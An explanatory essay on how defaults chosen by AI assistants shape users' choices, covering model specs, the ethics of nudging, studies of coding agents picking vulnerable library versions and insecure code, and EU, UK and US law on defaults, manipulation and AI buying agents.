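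OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". A new section covers how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to work out what someone prefers, which could make its suggestions more accurate and reduce the need for repeated questions.

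The practical difference may be small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

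Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. The version published in January 2026 lets businesses that build on Claude adjust many of its default behaviors within limits set by Anthropic, and lets them allow their users to do the same. On long tasks, where stopping to wait for an answer wastes time, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Going ahead without an answer is sensible when the choice really is easy to undo, but the user still has to notice it. In Ong and Vikati's audit, Claude Code usually picked a tool without asking.

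### Whose values a default should serve

So far, a good default has meant one that gives users what they need. Some people argue that defaults should also serve other ends, such as protecting animals or the climate.

Sunstein and Thaler, who wrote the classic defense of steering people through defaults, called the practice "libertarian paternalism" because it influences behavior without restricting choice. According to Carroll and colleagues' summary, Sunstein and Thaler argued in 2003 that an employer must choose some enrollment procedure and any procedure will have large effects, so it may as well choose one that helps.

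Sunstein and Thaler are right that some fallback is unavoidable, even when people are required to choose. The company with the compulsory form still needed a rule for employees who didn't return it, and it left them out of the plan. An assistant that asks a question and gets no answer must likewise either stop or pick something. But asking can make the number of people who end up with the fallback very small.

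Critics who object to defaults on grounds of autonomy accept that some default has to exist, but they care about its purpose. A default can save users trouble by approximating what they would choose for themselves. If it is meant to change what they choose, it replaces their judgment with someone else's, often without their noticing. OpenAI raises a related concern that if models decided which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

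Some animal welfare advocates reply that existing defaults aren't neutral either. An assistant that suggests chicken or shrimp to someone who asks for a quick dinner is following common habits, which can do a lot of harm. These advocates want assistants to suggest a plant-based dish when the user has stated no preference, explain why and offer a version with meat. A similar argument applies to suggesting a train or a nearby destination to someone who would otherwise fly.

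An invented example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose 80 percent of users prefer a dinner with meat and 20 percent prefer one without. If the assistant suggests the wrong kind, half of the affected users ask for another dish, a loss of 1, and half eat something they like less, a loss of 2. The average loss per affected user is 1.5.

| Default | Cost per user | Dinners with meat |
|---|---|---|
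| With meat | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 | 90% |
| Plant-based | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 40% |

The plant-based default leaves users 0.9 units worse off on average and prevents meat dinners for half of them. It is better overall only if each meat dinner does at least 1.8 units of harm to animals and the climate (0.9/0.5), which is slightly less than the disappointment of eating a dish one likes less. Someone who takes the suffering of farmed animals seriously will think the harm is far greater than that, while someone who gives it little weight will see only the loss to users. The calculation doesn't settle whose estimate the assistant should use, which is the question behind the autonomy objection.

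The benefit could also be smaller than the estimate in the table, because Jachimowicz and colleagues found weaker default effects for environmental choices. Users who feel that an assistant is pushing a cause may also trust its other suggestions less. An experiment that randomly suggested meat or plant-based dishes could measure how much the suggestions change what people cook. That measurement would replace the guess that half of users keep the suggested dish.

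Travel is harder because the inconvenience to the user is often greater and easier to see. If the train takes a day longer than the flight, most people will notice and switch, so defaulting to the train will annoy many travelers and prevent few flights. On routes where the two take about the same time, suggesting the train causes travelers little trouble, and people who disagree about the climate could accept it for its convenience.

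Advocates of ethical defaults also have to consider who else could use them. If a company may steer dinner suggestions toward plants because it believes that is right, a government could demand suggestions that favor its own farmers, and a meat producer could pay for the opposite default. Advocates can answer that commercial and political pressure on defaults already exists, and that an openly stated reason at least lets people object. But disclosing the reason doesn't settle whether the company had the authority to choose.

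For recipes, a less contentious option is for the assistant to ask once whether the user eats meat and remember the answer, or to suggest a curry that works with either chickpeas or chicken. People who have never considered a plant-based dinner would see one and still choose for themselves. Animal advocates may reasonably object that many people will keep choosing chicken out of habit, and that animals will suffer as a result.

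## Secure defaults in software that assistants write

The duty to set good defaults is best developed in software, partly because security is less contested than questions such as whether a recipe assistant should favor plant-based dinners. Almost nobody wants a login page that leaks passwords. Security agencies have also spent years working out what manufacturers owe customers who never change a setting.

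### From shared passwords to secure by default

Many home routers and security cameras used to come with the same password on every unit, often "admin". The manual told owners to change it, but many never did, so anyone who knew the factory password could get in. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. A manufacturer can prevent this by giving each device its own default password, or by having no default and making owners set a password before the device will connect.

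The broader idea of building security in from the start, known as secure by design, is over 50 years old. The newsletter Resilient Cyber traces it to the Ware Report, a study of computer security for the US Defense Department. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published principles for manufacturers. Their *Joint Guidance Security by Design and Default* defines secure-by-default products as secure "out of the box", with few or no changes to their settings and no extra charge for security features.

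CISA's *Overview* says the principles move much of the burden of staying secure from customers to manufacturers. One manufacturer can fix a password on 100,000 cameras more reliably than 100,000 owners can. But the principles are voluntary. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described them as an early step in the Biden administration's push to make software makers liable for vulnerabilities.

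The provider of a coding assistant is in much the same position as the camera manufacturer, because everyone who doesn't specify how login should work gets the assistant's usual login code.

### Ten models, 1,000 questions and the same old libraries

Most programs rely on libraries, and each library has many versions. When someone finds a security flaw in a library, public databases record which versions have it. Code can specify an exact version, as in "requests==2.31.0", and each new installation will then use that version until someone changes it. Developers who ask an assistant for a program rarely say which versions to use, so the assistant's choice is a default that few people notice.

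Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow since 2020 to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every question under two prompts. One asked for a version number in a comment next to each library, and the other asked for a separate file listing the libraries. The researchers then looked up each version in a vulnerability database from February 2026.

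With the comment prompt, 36.7 to 55.7 percent of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Across models, 63 to 75 percent of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Between 72 and 91 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

The models tended to specify old versions, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before each model's training cutoff. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had the most recent cutoff, January 2026, but its median version dated from June 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that older versions appear in more tutorials and projects, and so more often in training data. Training on newer data may therefore do little to make the specified versions more current.

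The models also tended to choose the same versions. For requests, a library that programs use to fetch web pages, 75 percent of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. At least nine of the ten models named version 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability, so companies that chose different assistants could still end up with the same flaw.

One of the study's examples of convergence is probably a mistake. When a model named no version, the researchers assumed the latest release, because an installer would normally choose it. They list Django 6.0.1, a version of a popular web framework, as the most common vulnerable choice, with 400 appearances across all ten models. But Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of nine of those models, so most of the 400 probably came from the researchers' assumption.

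The rule for filling in missing versions matters less for the main result. Four models named a version for more than 90 percent of the libraries they used, and between 46 and 52 percent of their answers still contained a vulnerable version. The rule matters much more for the prompt that asked for a separate file. GPT-5.4 named a version only 6 percent of the time with that prompt, so the researchers had filled in most of the vulnerable versions in its results.

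These figures also aren't rates for ordinary code, because Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and deliberately included many that developers seldom use. A flaw in a library may do no harm if the program never uses the affected part. The study doesn't compare the models with human developers, who also use old versions, or test agents that can look up versions before installing them.

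Many of the versions didn't work either. About 11 percent of the library uses under the comment prompt did not name a valid published version, often because the model had made up a plausible number. On a separate set of 724 tasks with ready-made tests, nine of the ten models passed less than 20 percent of the time when the researchers installed the versions the models had named. Most failures happened during installation, before any test could run.

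### Why a warning failed and a list worked

Wang and colleagues then tried to get safer versions, either by telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities or by giving them a specific version of each library to use. Where possible, this was the newest release with no known vulnerability. The table shows the share of answers that contained a vulnerable version.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of ten models |
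|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 46.2% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Instruction to avoid vulnerable versions | 44.0% | 54.8% | 49.7% |
| List of versions to use | 10.9% | 15.0% | 19.2% |

The instruction made almost no difference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. To follow the instruction, a model has to know which version numbers have vulnerabilities. It may have seen the warnings in training, but Wang and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably connect those warnings to a version number while writing code.

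The list supplied that information. It can also include vulnerabilities discovered after the model's training, which the model could not recall. Some risk remained because about 9 percent of the libraries had known vulnerabilities in every release, and the models sometimes added libraries that weren't on the list.

Safer versions usually also made the code work better. With the list, Gemini's pass rate on the tasks with tests rose from 18 to 52 percent. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 49 to 47 percent, but its versions had mostly installed without trouble before.

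Asking users which version to install would work poorly, since few know which ones are safe. Fixing the problem later can also be difficult. According to Wang and colleagues, 95 percent of the vulnerable versions had no safe replacement within the same major version, so a developer who finds the problem may have to rewrite code to fit a much different release. The assistant can avoid that work by looking up a safe version before it writes the code. When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI's support channel replied that there was "no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions". A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

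### Flaws in the code itself

An assistant can use safe libraries and still write insecure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this with 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each one and asked six agents to replace it, giving them a description of what the code should do but not mentioning security. Each vulnerability produced three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and then attacked the running program.

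The agents wrote working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. The agent running Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1 percent, and the others did so for 16.4 to 24.7 percent. At least 65 percent of each agent's working solutions were therefore insecure, because even the highest secure rate, 25.1 percent, is only about a third of the lowest working rate, 73.6 percent.

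This result shows that users can't judge whether code is secure by checking that it works. It doesn't show that two-thirds of agents' everyday code is insecure, or that agents do worse than people. Wu and colleagues favored difficult cases, human programmers had already made a security mistake in every one, and the agents had no internet access.

The agents almost never wrote secure code when the right behavior depended on a policy that the description left out, such as who may open a customer's file. Similar flaws are common in real applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports 1,186 vulnerabilities in vibe-coded applications, whose makers described what they wanted and left the code to AI. The largest category was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, and it affected 64 percent of the applications.

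These flaws need a different remedy from the one for vulnerable libraries. An agent can look up a safe version of a library, but no database lists who should be able to open a particular company's files. The user probably knows, so asking is worth the interruption. Until the user answers, the safest default is to let only a file's owner open it.

Existing code can also act as a default. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the surrounding code was. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application next to unrelated ones, where insecure neighbors lowered the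 share of applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 points, compared with having no neighbors.

General security warnings reduced the copying but didn't stop it. They may have worked better here than in the library study because the agent could see the flaw in the code, whereas the version number 2.31.0 doesn't look unsafe. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure solutions to the C and C++ tasks, the agents identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time. A provider could catch many of these mistakes by having the agent review its code by default before handing it over.

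Users may not fix security flaws that the agent misses, because people who trust the code have little reason to change it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

### The NCSC's position on coding tools

On March 24, 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting in San Francisco, that vibe coding could produce software safer than the flawed code people write by hand. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, Horne said developers must design and train coding tools "from the outset" so that they don't introduce or spread vulnerabilities.

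The NCSC published a blog post the same day, "Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)". SaaS (software as a service) is software that companies rent online. In the post, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI-written code currently poses intolerable risks for many organizations, but that its business benefits will lead more of them to use it. He therefore wants models to write secure code by default. The post also recommends AI review of all code, strict rules that limit what a program can do even if an attacker takes it over, and hosting platforms that contain the damage from bad code.

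The additional safeguards matter because training can't teach a model about flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, a rule that stops a program from contacting unfamiliar websites could limit an attack through a library that everyone thought was safe.

CISA's principles were for companies that make software products. The NCSC is now asking the same of companies whose tools write software, but its advice isn't binding and doesn't specify how secure an assistant's code must be.

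### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes secure defaults a legal requirement for "products with digital elements", which include both devices and software. Under Annex I, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirements apply, a product must:

- have a secure-by-default configuration, and let the user restore its original state
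- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market
- install security updates automatically by default, where applicable, with an easy way to opt out

A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a configuration other than the secure default for a custom-made product. The European Union (2024) defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could effectively use under practical conditions, so a product doesn't automatically break the law by including a library that is listed in a vulnerability database.

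Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then must meet its requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. The reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026, and cover older products too. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available.

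The duty falls on the manufacturer of the finished product, meaning whoever puts it on the market after developing it or having it developed. A company that sells an app written by an assistant must make sure the app meets the requirements. It must also take care that components from other suppliers, including free libraries, don't make the app insecure. And it must keep a list of at least the libraries the app uses directly, which should at least show which ones the assistant chose.

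The assistant's provider has no comparable duty for code that its customers sell. A downloadable coding agent is probably a product in its own right, so the provider would have to deliver the agent itself in a secure configuration. But Annex I doesn't clearly extend that requirement to every program the agent writes. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators will probably rely on it.

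The Act also leaves out a lot of the software that assistants write.

| Software an assistant wrote | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A phone app sold in the EU, and the company's own online database that it needs to work | Yes |
| A website with a login page | Only if a product needs the website in order to work |
| A free, open-source program that its maker doesn't profit from | Generally not |
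| A tool that a company builds only for its own staff | Probably not, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone |

The last case may become more common. The Record reports that the NCSC expects AI to make it cheaper for companies to build software themselves instead of renting it. If so, companies that the Act doesn't cover could build more of the software they now rent from vendors that it does cover, which would make the assistant's defaults more important.

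Even where the Act applies, placing the duty on manufacturers can be inefficient. If an assistant gives 10,000 of them the same vulnerable library, each has to find and replace it, although the provider could have prevented the problem with one change. But only the manufacturer knows what the product is for and what data it will hold. A provider can stop an agent from installing libraries with serious known flaws, but it can't decide which employees should have access to a hospital's records.

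### A test before each release

Before releasing a new model or an update to its coding agent, a provider could test the agent's defaults as follows:

1. Write 700 ordinary requests that involve security but don't mention it, such as "let users upload a profile picture". Keep them out of the model's training data.
2. Give each request to both the current agent and the new one, with the settings and web access that users normally get. Use empty folders for some requests and existing projects for others, including projects that already contain a flaw.
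3. List every library version that ends up in each program, including those the installer chose, and check them against that day's vulnerability database.
4. Test whether each program works, and then attack it. Try the attacks beforehand on one program with the flaw and one without it, to make sure they can tell the difference.
5. Compare the two agents' results, using limits set before the test.

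The attacks are necessary because scanners that check code for known problems can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study of code from GitHub Copilot in which a scanner found the weakness the researchers were looking for in 18 percent of samples, while people found it in 74 percent. Testing whether the program works matters just as much, because a program that does nothing would withstand every attack.

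A provider should block a release if the agent even once sets a shared or blank password, or installs a library with a known high or critical vulnerability when a safe version would work. For other flaws, the provider could block the release if the share of programs that both work and are secure falls by more than a set amount.

If a particular failure never occurs in 700 requests, its true rate is probably below about 0.4 percent, which could still mean up to 4,000 unsafe programs per million. Comparing agents on 700 requests each gives a roughly 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in insecure programs from 10 to 15 percent. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 percent would take nearly 15,000 requests per agent.

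The provider should also report how often the most common flaw appears, since a single attack could work on every program that has it.

Library checks have to continue after the release, because a newly discovered vulnerability can make the library version an agent usually picks unsafe overnight. The provider should check the libraries the agent picks most often against the database every day.

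## What existing law requires of defaults

Outside cybersecurity, most law on defaults concerns forms, websites and pension plans, and legislators wrote much of it before people took advice from AI assistants. Some of these laws forbid a default, some require a particular one, and others let a company set the default on conditions that protect the people who end up with it.

### Defaults the law forbids

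Airlines used to pre-tick the box for travel insurance, so passengers who overlooked it paid for cover they had not asked for. Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011) requires a seller to get the customer's express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main product. If the seller relied on a default that the customer had to reject, the customer can reclaim the extra payment.

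The rule covers extras, not the main purchase, so it doesn't limit which hotel an assistant can suggest. It was also written for forms that people fill in themselves. If an agent books a flight and leaves a pre-ticked insurance box alone, the airline has still relied on a default, and the passenger has a good claim to a refund. But if the box was empty and the agent ticked it because insurance seemed sensible, the airline has what looks like express consent, even though the passenger never considered insurance. The directive doesn't settle whether an agent's tick counts as express consent.

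Pre-ticked boxes can't establish consent to tracking either. In 2013 a company called Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing an analytics service to place cookies on the user's device and follow their browsing. A federation of German consumer groups sued, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the pre-ticked box was not valid consent. A user who leaves such a box alone may not have read the text beside it, or even noticed the box, so nobody can tell whether they agreed.

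The same reasoning fits many advice defaults, because users may never notice them. But the *Planet49* judgment applies only where the law requires consent, and no law requires a developer's consent to a choice of library. The company behind an assistant therefore can't treat a user's silence as permission to track them, though it can treat it as acceptance of the defaults in the assistant's answers.

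### Defaults the law prescribes

Under Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organization that decides how and why to use personal data must, by default, use only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. It must not make the data available to an unlimited audience unless the person takes some action. In 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default.

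An assistant's provider has to follow the GDPR's rule on defaults in its own service, for example when it decides how long to keep conversations. The rule has much less influence over what the assistant suggests. If a developer asks for a sign-up form and the assistant adds a date-of-birth field that the website doesn't need, the website's operator is responsible for collecting the unnecessary data, because the GDPR only encourages software makers to design products with data protection in mind. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly places responsibility on the manufacturer of the finished product.

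### Pension defaults with conditions attached

Like the company Madrian and Shea studied, many American employers once made a money market fund the default investment, partly because they feared lawsuits if a riskier default lost money. Congress changed the law in 2006, and a Labor Department rule followed in 2007. If an employee makes no choice and the plan puts their money in a "qualified default investment alternative", the law treats the employee as having chosen it. The plan's managers are then not liable for losses that result from the investment, provided they meet conditions such as these:

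- The default has to be an approved type, such as a fund whose mix of investments suits the employee's age. A money market fund qualifies only for the first 120 days.
- Employees generally have to receive notice at least 30 days before the first investment, and again every year.
- Employees must be able to move their money at least once every three months, and the plan can't charge them for moving it in the first 90 days.
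- The managers must still take care in selecting and monitoring the default.

An employer can still use another default, but without this protection.

Since April 2015, the UK has capped annual charges in the default funds of workplace pensions that employers use for automatic enrollment. The cap is 0.75 percent of a member's savings, or £150 on savings of £20,000. It excludes the costs of buying and selling investments and, since 2023, certain performance fees.

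The definition of a default in UK pension rules is unusually broad. It includes the fund that receives a worker's contributions when the worker makes no choice. It also includes some funds that workers actively chose, if at least 80 percent of an employer's contributing workers were in the fund when the rules began to apply to that employer. A fund can count as a default because most workers are in it, even if nobody preselected it, and a popular suggestion from an assistant is a default in much the same sense.

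However, neither country's rules cover an assistant that tells an employee which fund to pick, and following its advice can take the employee out of the protected default. A British worker who switches funds at an assistant's suggestion has made an active choice, so the new fund may charge more than 0.75 percent. Rules on financial advice might apply to the assistant's provider, but they depend on the kind of advice, not on how many people follow the same suggestion.

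### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies directly to what an assistant says. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
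4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A randomized experiment can provide evidence for the third condition. Greubel and colleagues provided such evidence with an experiment in which a chatbot promoted the worse of two funds. A bank that instructed its chatbot to do the same to customers with real savings could meet all four conditions. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

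An ordinary advice default would rarely break this rule, however many people followed it. An assistant that recommends Marriott because Marriott was common in its training data isn't using a purposefully manipulative technique. The harm is also often small per person and large only in total. If a million users each overpay by €5, a regulator may struggle to show significant harm, although the Act also mentions harm to groups. A separate rule requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but not which choices the AI made for them.

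### The Digital Services Act and the assistants it covers

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Online platforms are services that store what users supply and make it available to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 usually won't apply to an answer in a private chat, because the answer goes to only one person. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's general consumer law already covers. *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a brief by the German consumer policy advisory council SVRV, cites the scope of Article 25 as an example of unclear law that is hard to enforce.

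The DSA's rules on systemic risk could reach further. Once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its provider must assess the risks the service creates, including risks to consumer protection and public health, and take steps to reduce them. Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, so these duties cover them.

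ChatGPT's position is less certain. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, but in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. If it were designated as a search engine, OpenAI would have to assess systemic risks, but Article 25 would not apply because it covers only platforms. The designation also might not cover answers that involve no web search, such as a dinner plan or a piece of code.

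A designated service must assess and reduce risks, but even then no particular suggestion is automatically unlawful. A provider might conclude that sending most travelers to the same few hotel chains is not a systemic risk.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on November 11, 2026. It would replace the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each member state had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly across the EU. The proposal keeps the substance of the directive, including its list of banned practices, and adds new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

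The existing list bans showing search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for its position. The ban covers searches by keyword, phrase "or other input", so it probably applies when someone asks a chatbot for running shoes. It does not cover suggestions that nobody paid for.

The new Article 10 closely follows the wording of Article 25 of the DSA but is broader, applying to every business with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Certain designs would be illegal in all circumstances. The full list of banned practices has 62 entries, according to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, and ten of them are dark patterns, meaning interface designs that trick or pressure people. One of the ten is making it seem that the highlighted option is the only one available. The Commission could add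 more dark patterns to the list without a new law.

An assistant's app is an online interface, so Article 10 would apply to a misleading "buy" button inside a chat. It is less clear whether the wording of an answer counts as part of the interface's design. An assistant that falsely presents one hotel as the only one with rooms would probably break either Article 10 or the older ban on misleading claims. If it names one hotel and omits the others, it has made no false claim, so a regulator would have to show that the omission distorted the user's decision.

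The proposal also covers only commercial practices toward consumers. A developer who asks for a database at work isn't a consumer, so none of these rules would apply. An unpaid suggestion of another company's product might not count as a commercial practice either.

The proposal treats defaults differently depending on the subject, as the table shows.

| Subject | What happens if the consumer does nothing |
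|---|---|
| The end of a free trial | No paid contract begins |
| Paid virtual currencies in products aimed at minors | They stay off until a parent approves them |
| Autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features | They stay on |
| How independently a buying agent can act | There is no default, because the consumer has to choose |

The rule on free trials would reverse a common default, since many trials now turn into paid subscriptions unless the customer cancels. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, welcomes the change but criticizes its scope. The rule covers only trials that are entirely free, so a company could avoid it by charging €1 (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*).

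### Agents that buy things

Busch says that neither the DSA nor the AI Act regulates AI buying agents. Article 26 of the proposal would regulate them, covering software that can conclude contracts for its user without human intervention, whether a retailer or an independent company provides it. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry in Legal 500, explains the details.

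On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or none. They could change this choice at any time. A company studied by Carroll and colleagues similarly made new employees decide about their pension. A separate article bans conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules, so a provider couldn't use a misleading screen to push people toward the option with no confirmation.

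Before the consumer confirms a purchase, the agent must show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. The order therefore remains a draft until the consumer confirms it, which makes it easier to override than a completed order. But the consumer can't tell from the price and the seller's name which alternatives the agent passed over.

If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen not to confirm anything. As Legal 500 points out, an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone where one funded by commissions would have to ask. Providers that want to sell fully automatic shopping would therefore have a reason to give up commissions. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that the disclosure itself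 may protect people less.

Article 26 leaves several gaps. An agent that always buys the same brand because of its training data has no conflict of interest to disclose. If an assistant recommends a hotel and the user books it separately, the assistant has probably not proposed a contract, so the article's duties wouldn't apply. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it doesn't cover an agent that moves someone's savings.

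Busch called for rules on such agents in a 2025 research paper, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025), and considers the new rules especially important. Dolejš notes that the Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work, so Busch's praise is not entirely independent.

The UK is relying on the law it already has. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), its consumer regulator, published a report and guidance on AI agents in March 2026. According to Black's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers*, the CMA holds that consumer law applies to an agent's conduct just as it does to a person's. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* adds that fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and that the CMA worries about people delegating purchases in ways they can no longer easily check.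 Existing law protects British consumers now, but without the choice of confirmation settings that Article 26 would give them.

### Criticism of the proposal

The sharpest dispute is over whether features that can encourage compulsive use should be off by default. Article 17 would require companies to let people turn off such features, including autoplay, streaks that reward daily visits and certain interactions with AI. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience.

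Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the decision by saying that many adults like such features, for example when a streak helps them exercise or learn a language. Two members of the European Parliament disagree, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, predicts another "stupid cookie banner" that asks people to choose settings on every site.

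Virkkunen's point shows that some people would want to turn the features on, but not that everyone should start with them on. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weak evidence about the public, because people who answer such consultations tend to care about the subject already. Research on defaults is more relevant, since it suggests many people will keep whichever setting they are given, including some who would prefer the other. An off-by-default rule could still lead to constant requests to turn the features on, but the proposal lists repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision as a dark pattern, which should limit this.

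Domínguez de Olazábal also asks how Article 17 fits with the general ban on manipulative design. If a feature is manipulative enough to violate Article 10, a company should not be able to defend it by saying that users can turn it off. The same question could arise for an assistant whose settings let users turn off sponsored suggestions.

Consumer groups had asked for a more general rule. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer association, wanted a principle of fairness "by design and by default". The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, recommended that apps and websites not personalize content by default. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) summarizes the proposal's "fairness by design" as the option to turn addictive features off. A general duty of fairness by default could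 have covered an assistant's unpaid suggestions, though courts would have had to decide what a fair suggestion is.

The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, instead wanted the law to state that a business breaches its duty of professional care if it exploits a "digital asymmetry", such as knowing far more than the customer. This could apply to an assistant that uses what it has learned about someone to sell to them, though it would hardly apply to one that gives everybody the same honest but unsuitable suggestion.

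In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and two colleagues (2026) reviewed the proposal on the day it came out. They welcome the Commission's power to update the list of dark patterns, but want that power to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. They also consider the Act's title misleading, because the regulation would govern shops as well as websites. Neither criticism has much bearing on assistants, and the reviewers leave open whether the rules on AI agents would protect consumers well.

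### Which assistant comes preinstalled

Other rules concern which assistant people use. In August 2024, a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default. The court set out remedies in September 2025 and completed them that December. They also apply to Google's AI products, so that it can't repeat the strategy with assistants.

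A court order bars Google for six years from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can't require phone makers to preinstall Gemini in order to get its app store, or stop them from offering a rival assistant. Any deal that makes a Google search or AI product the default can last no more than a year. But Google can still pay to be the default, and the court refused to require a choice screen, which would have asked users to pick a search engine. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February. Google asked to suspend, during the appeal, the requirement that it share data with competitors, but said it would comply with the limits on its contracts.

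A yearly deal gives rivals a regular chance to bid for the default position. It may change less for users, whose phones will still come with one assistant and who will have no particular reason to look for another. The order also does not affect what an assistant recommends.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, to let users easily change certain defaults and to show them a choice screen for search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. But the choice screen is compulsory only for services that the European Commission has named, and its first list, in September 2023, included search engines and browsers but no virtual assistant.

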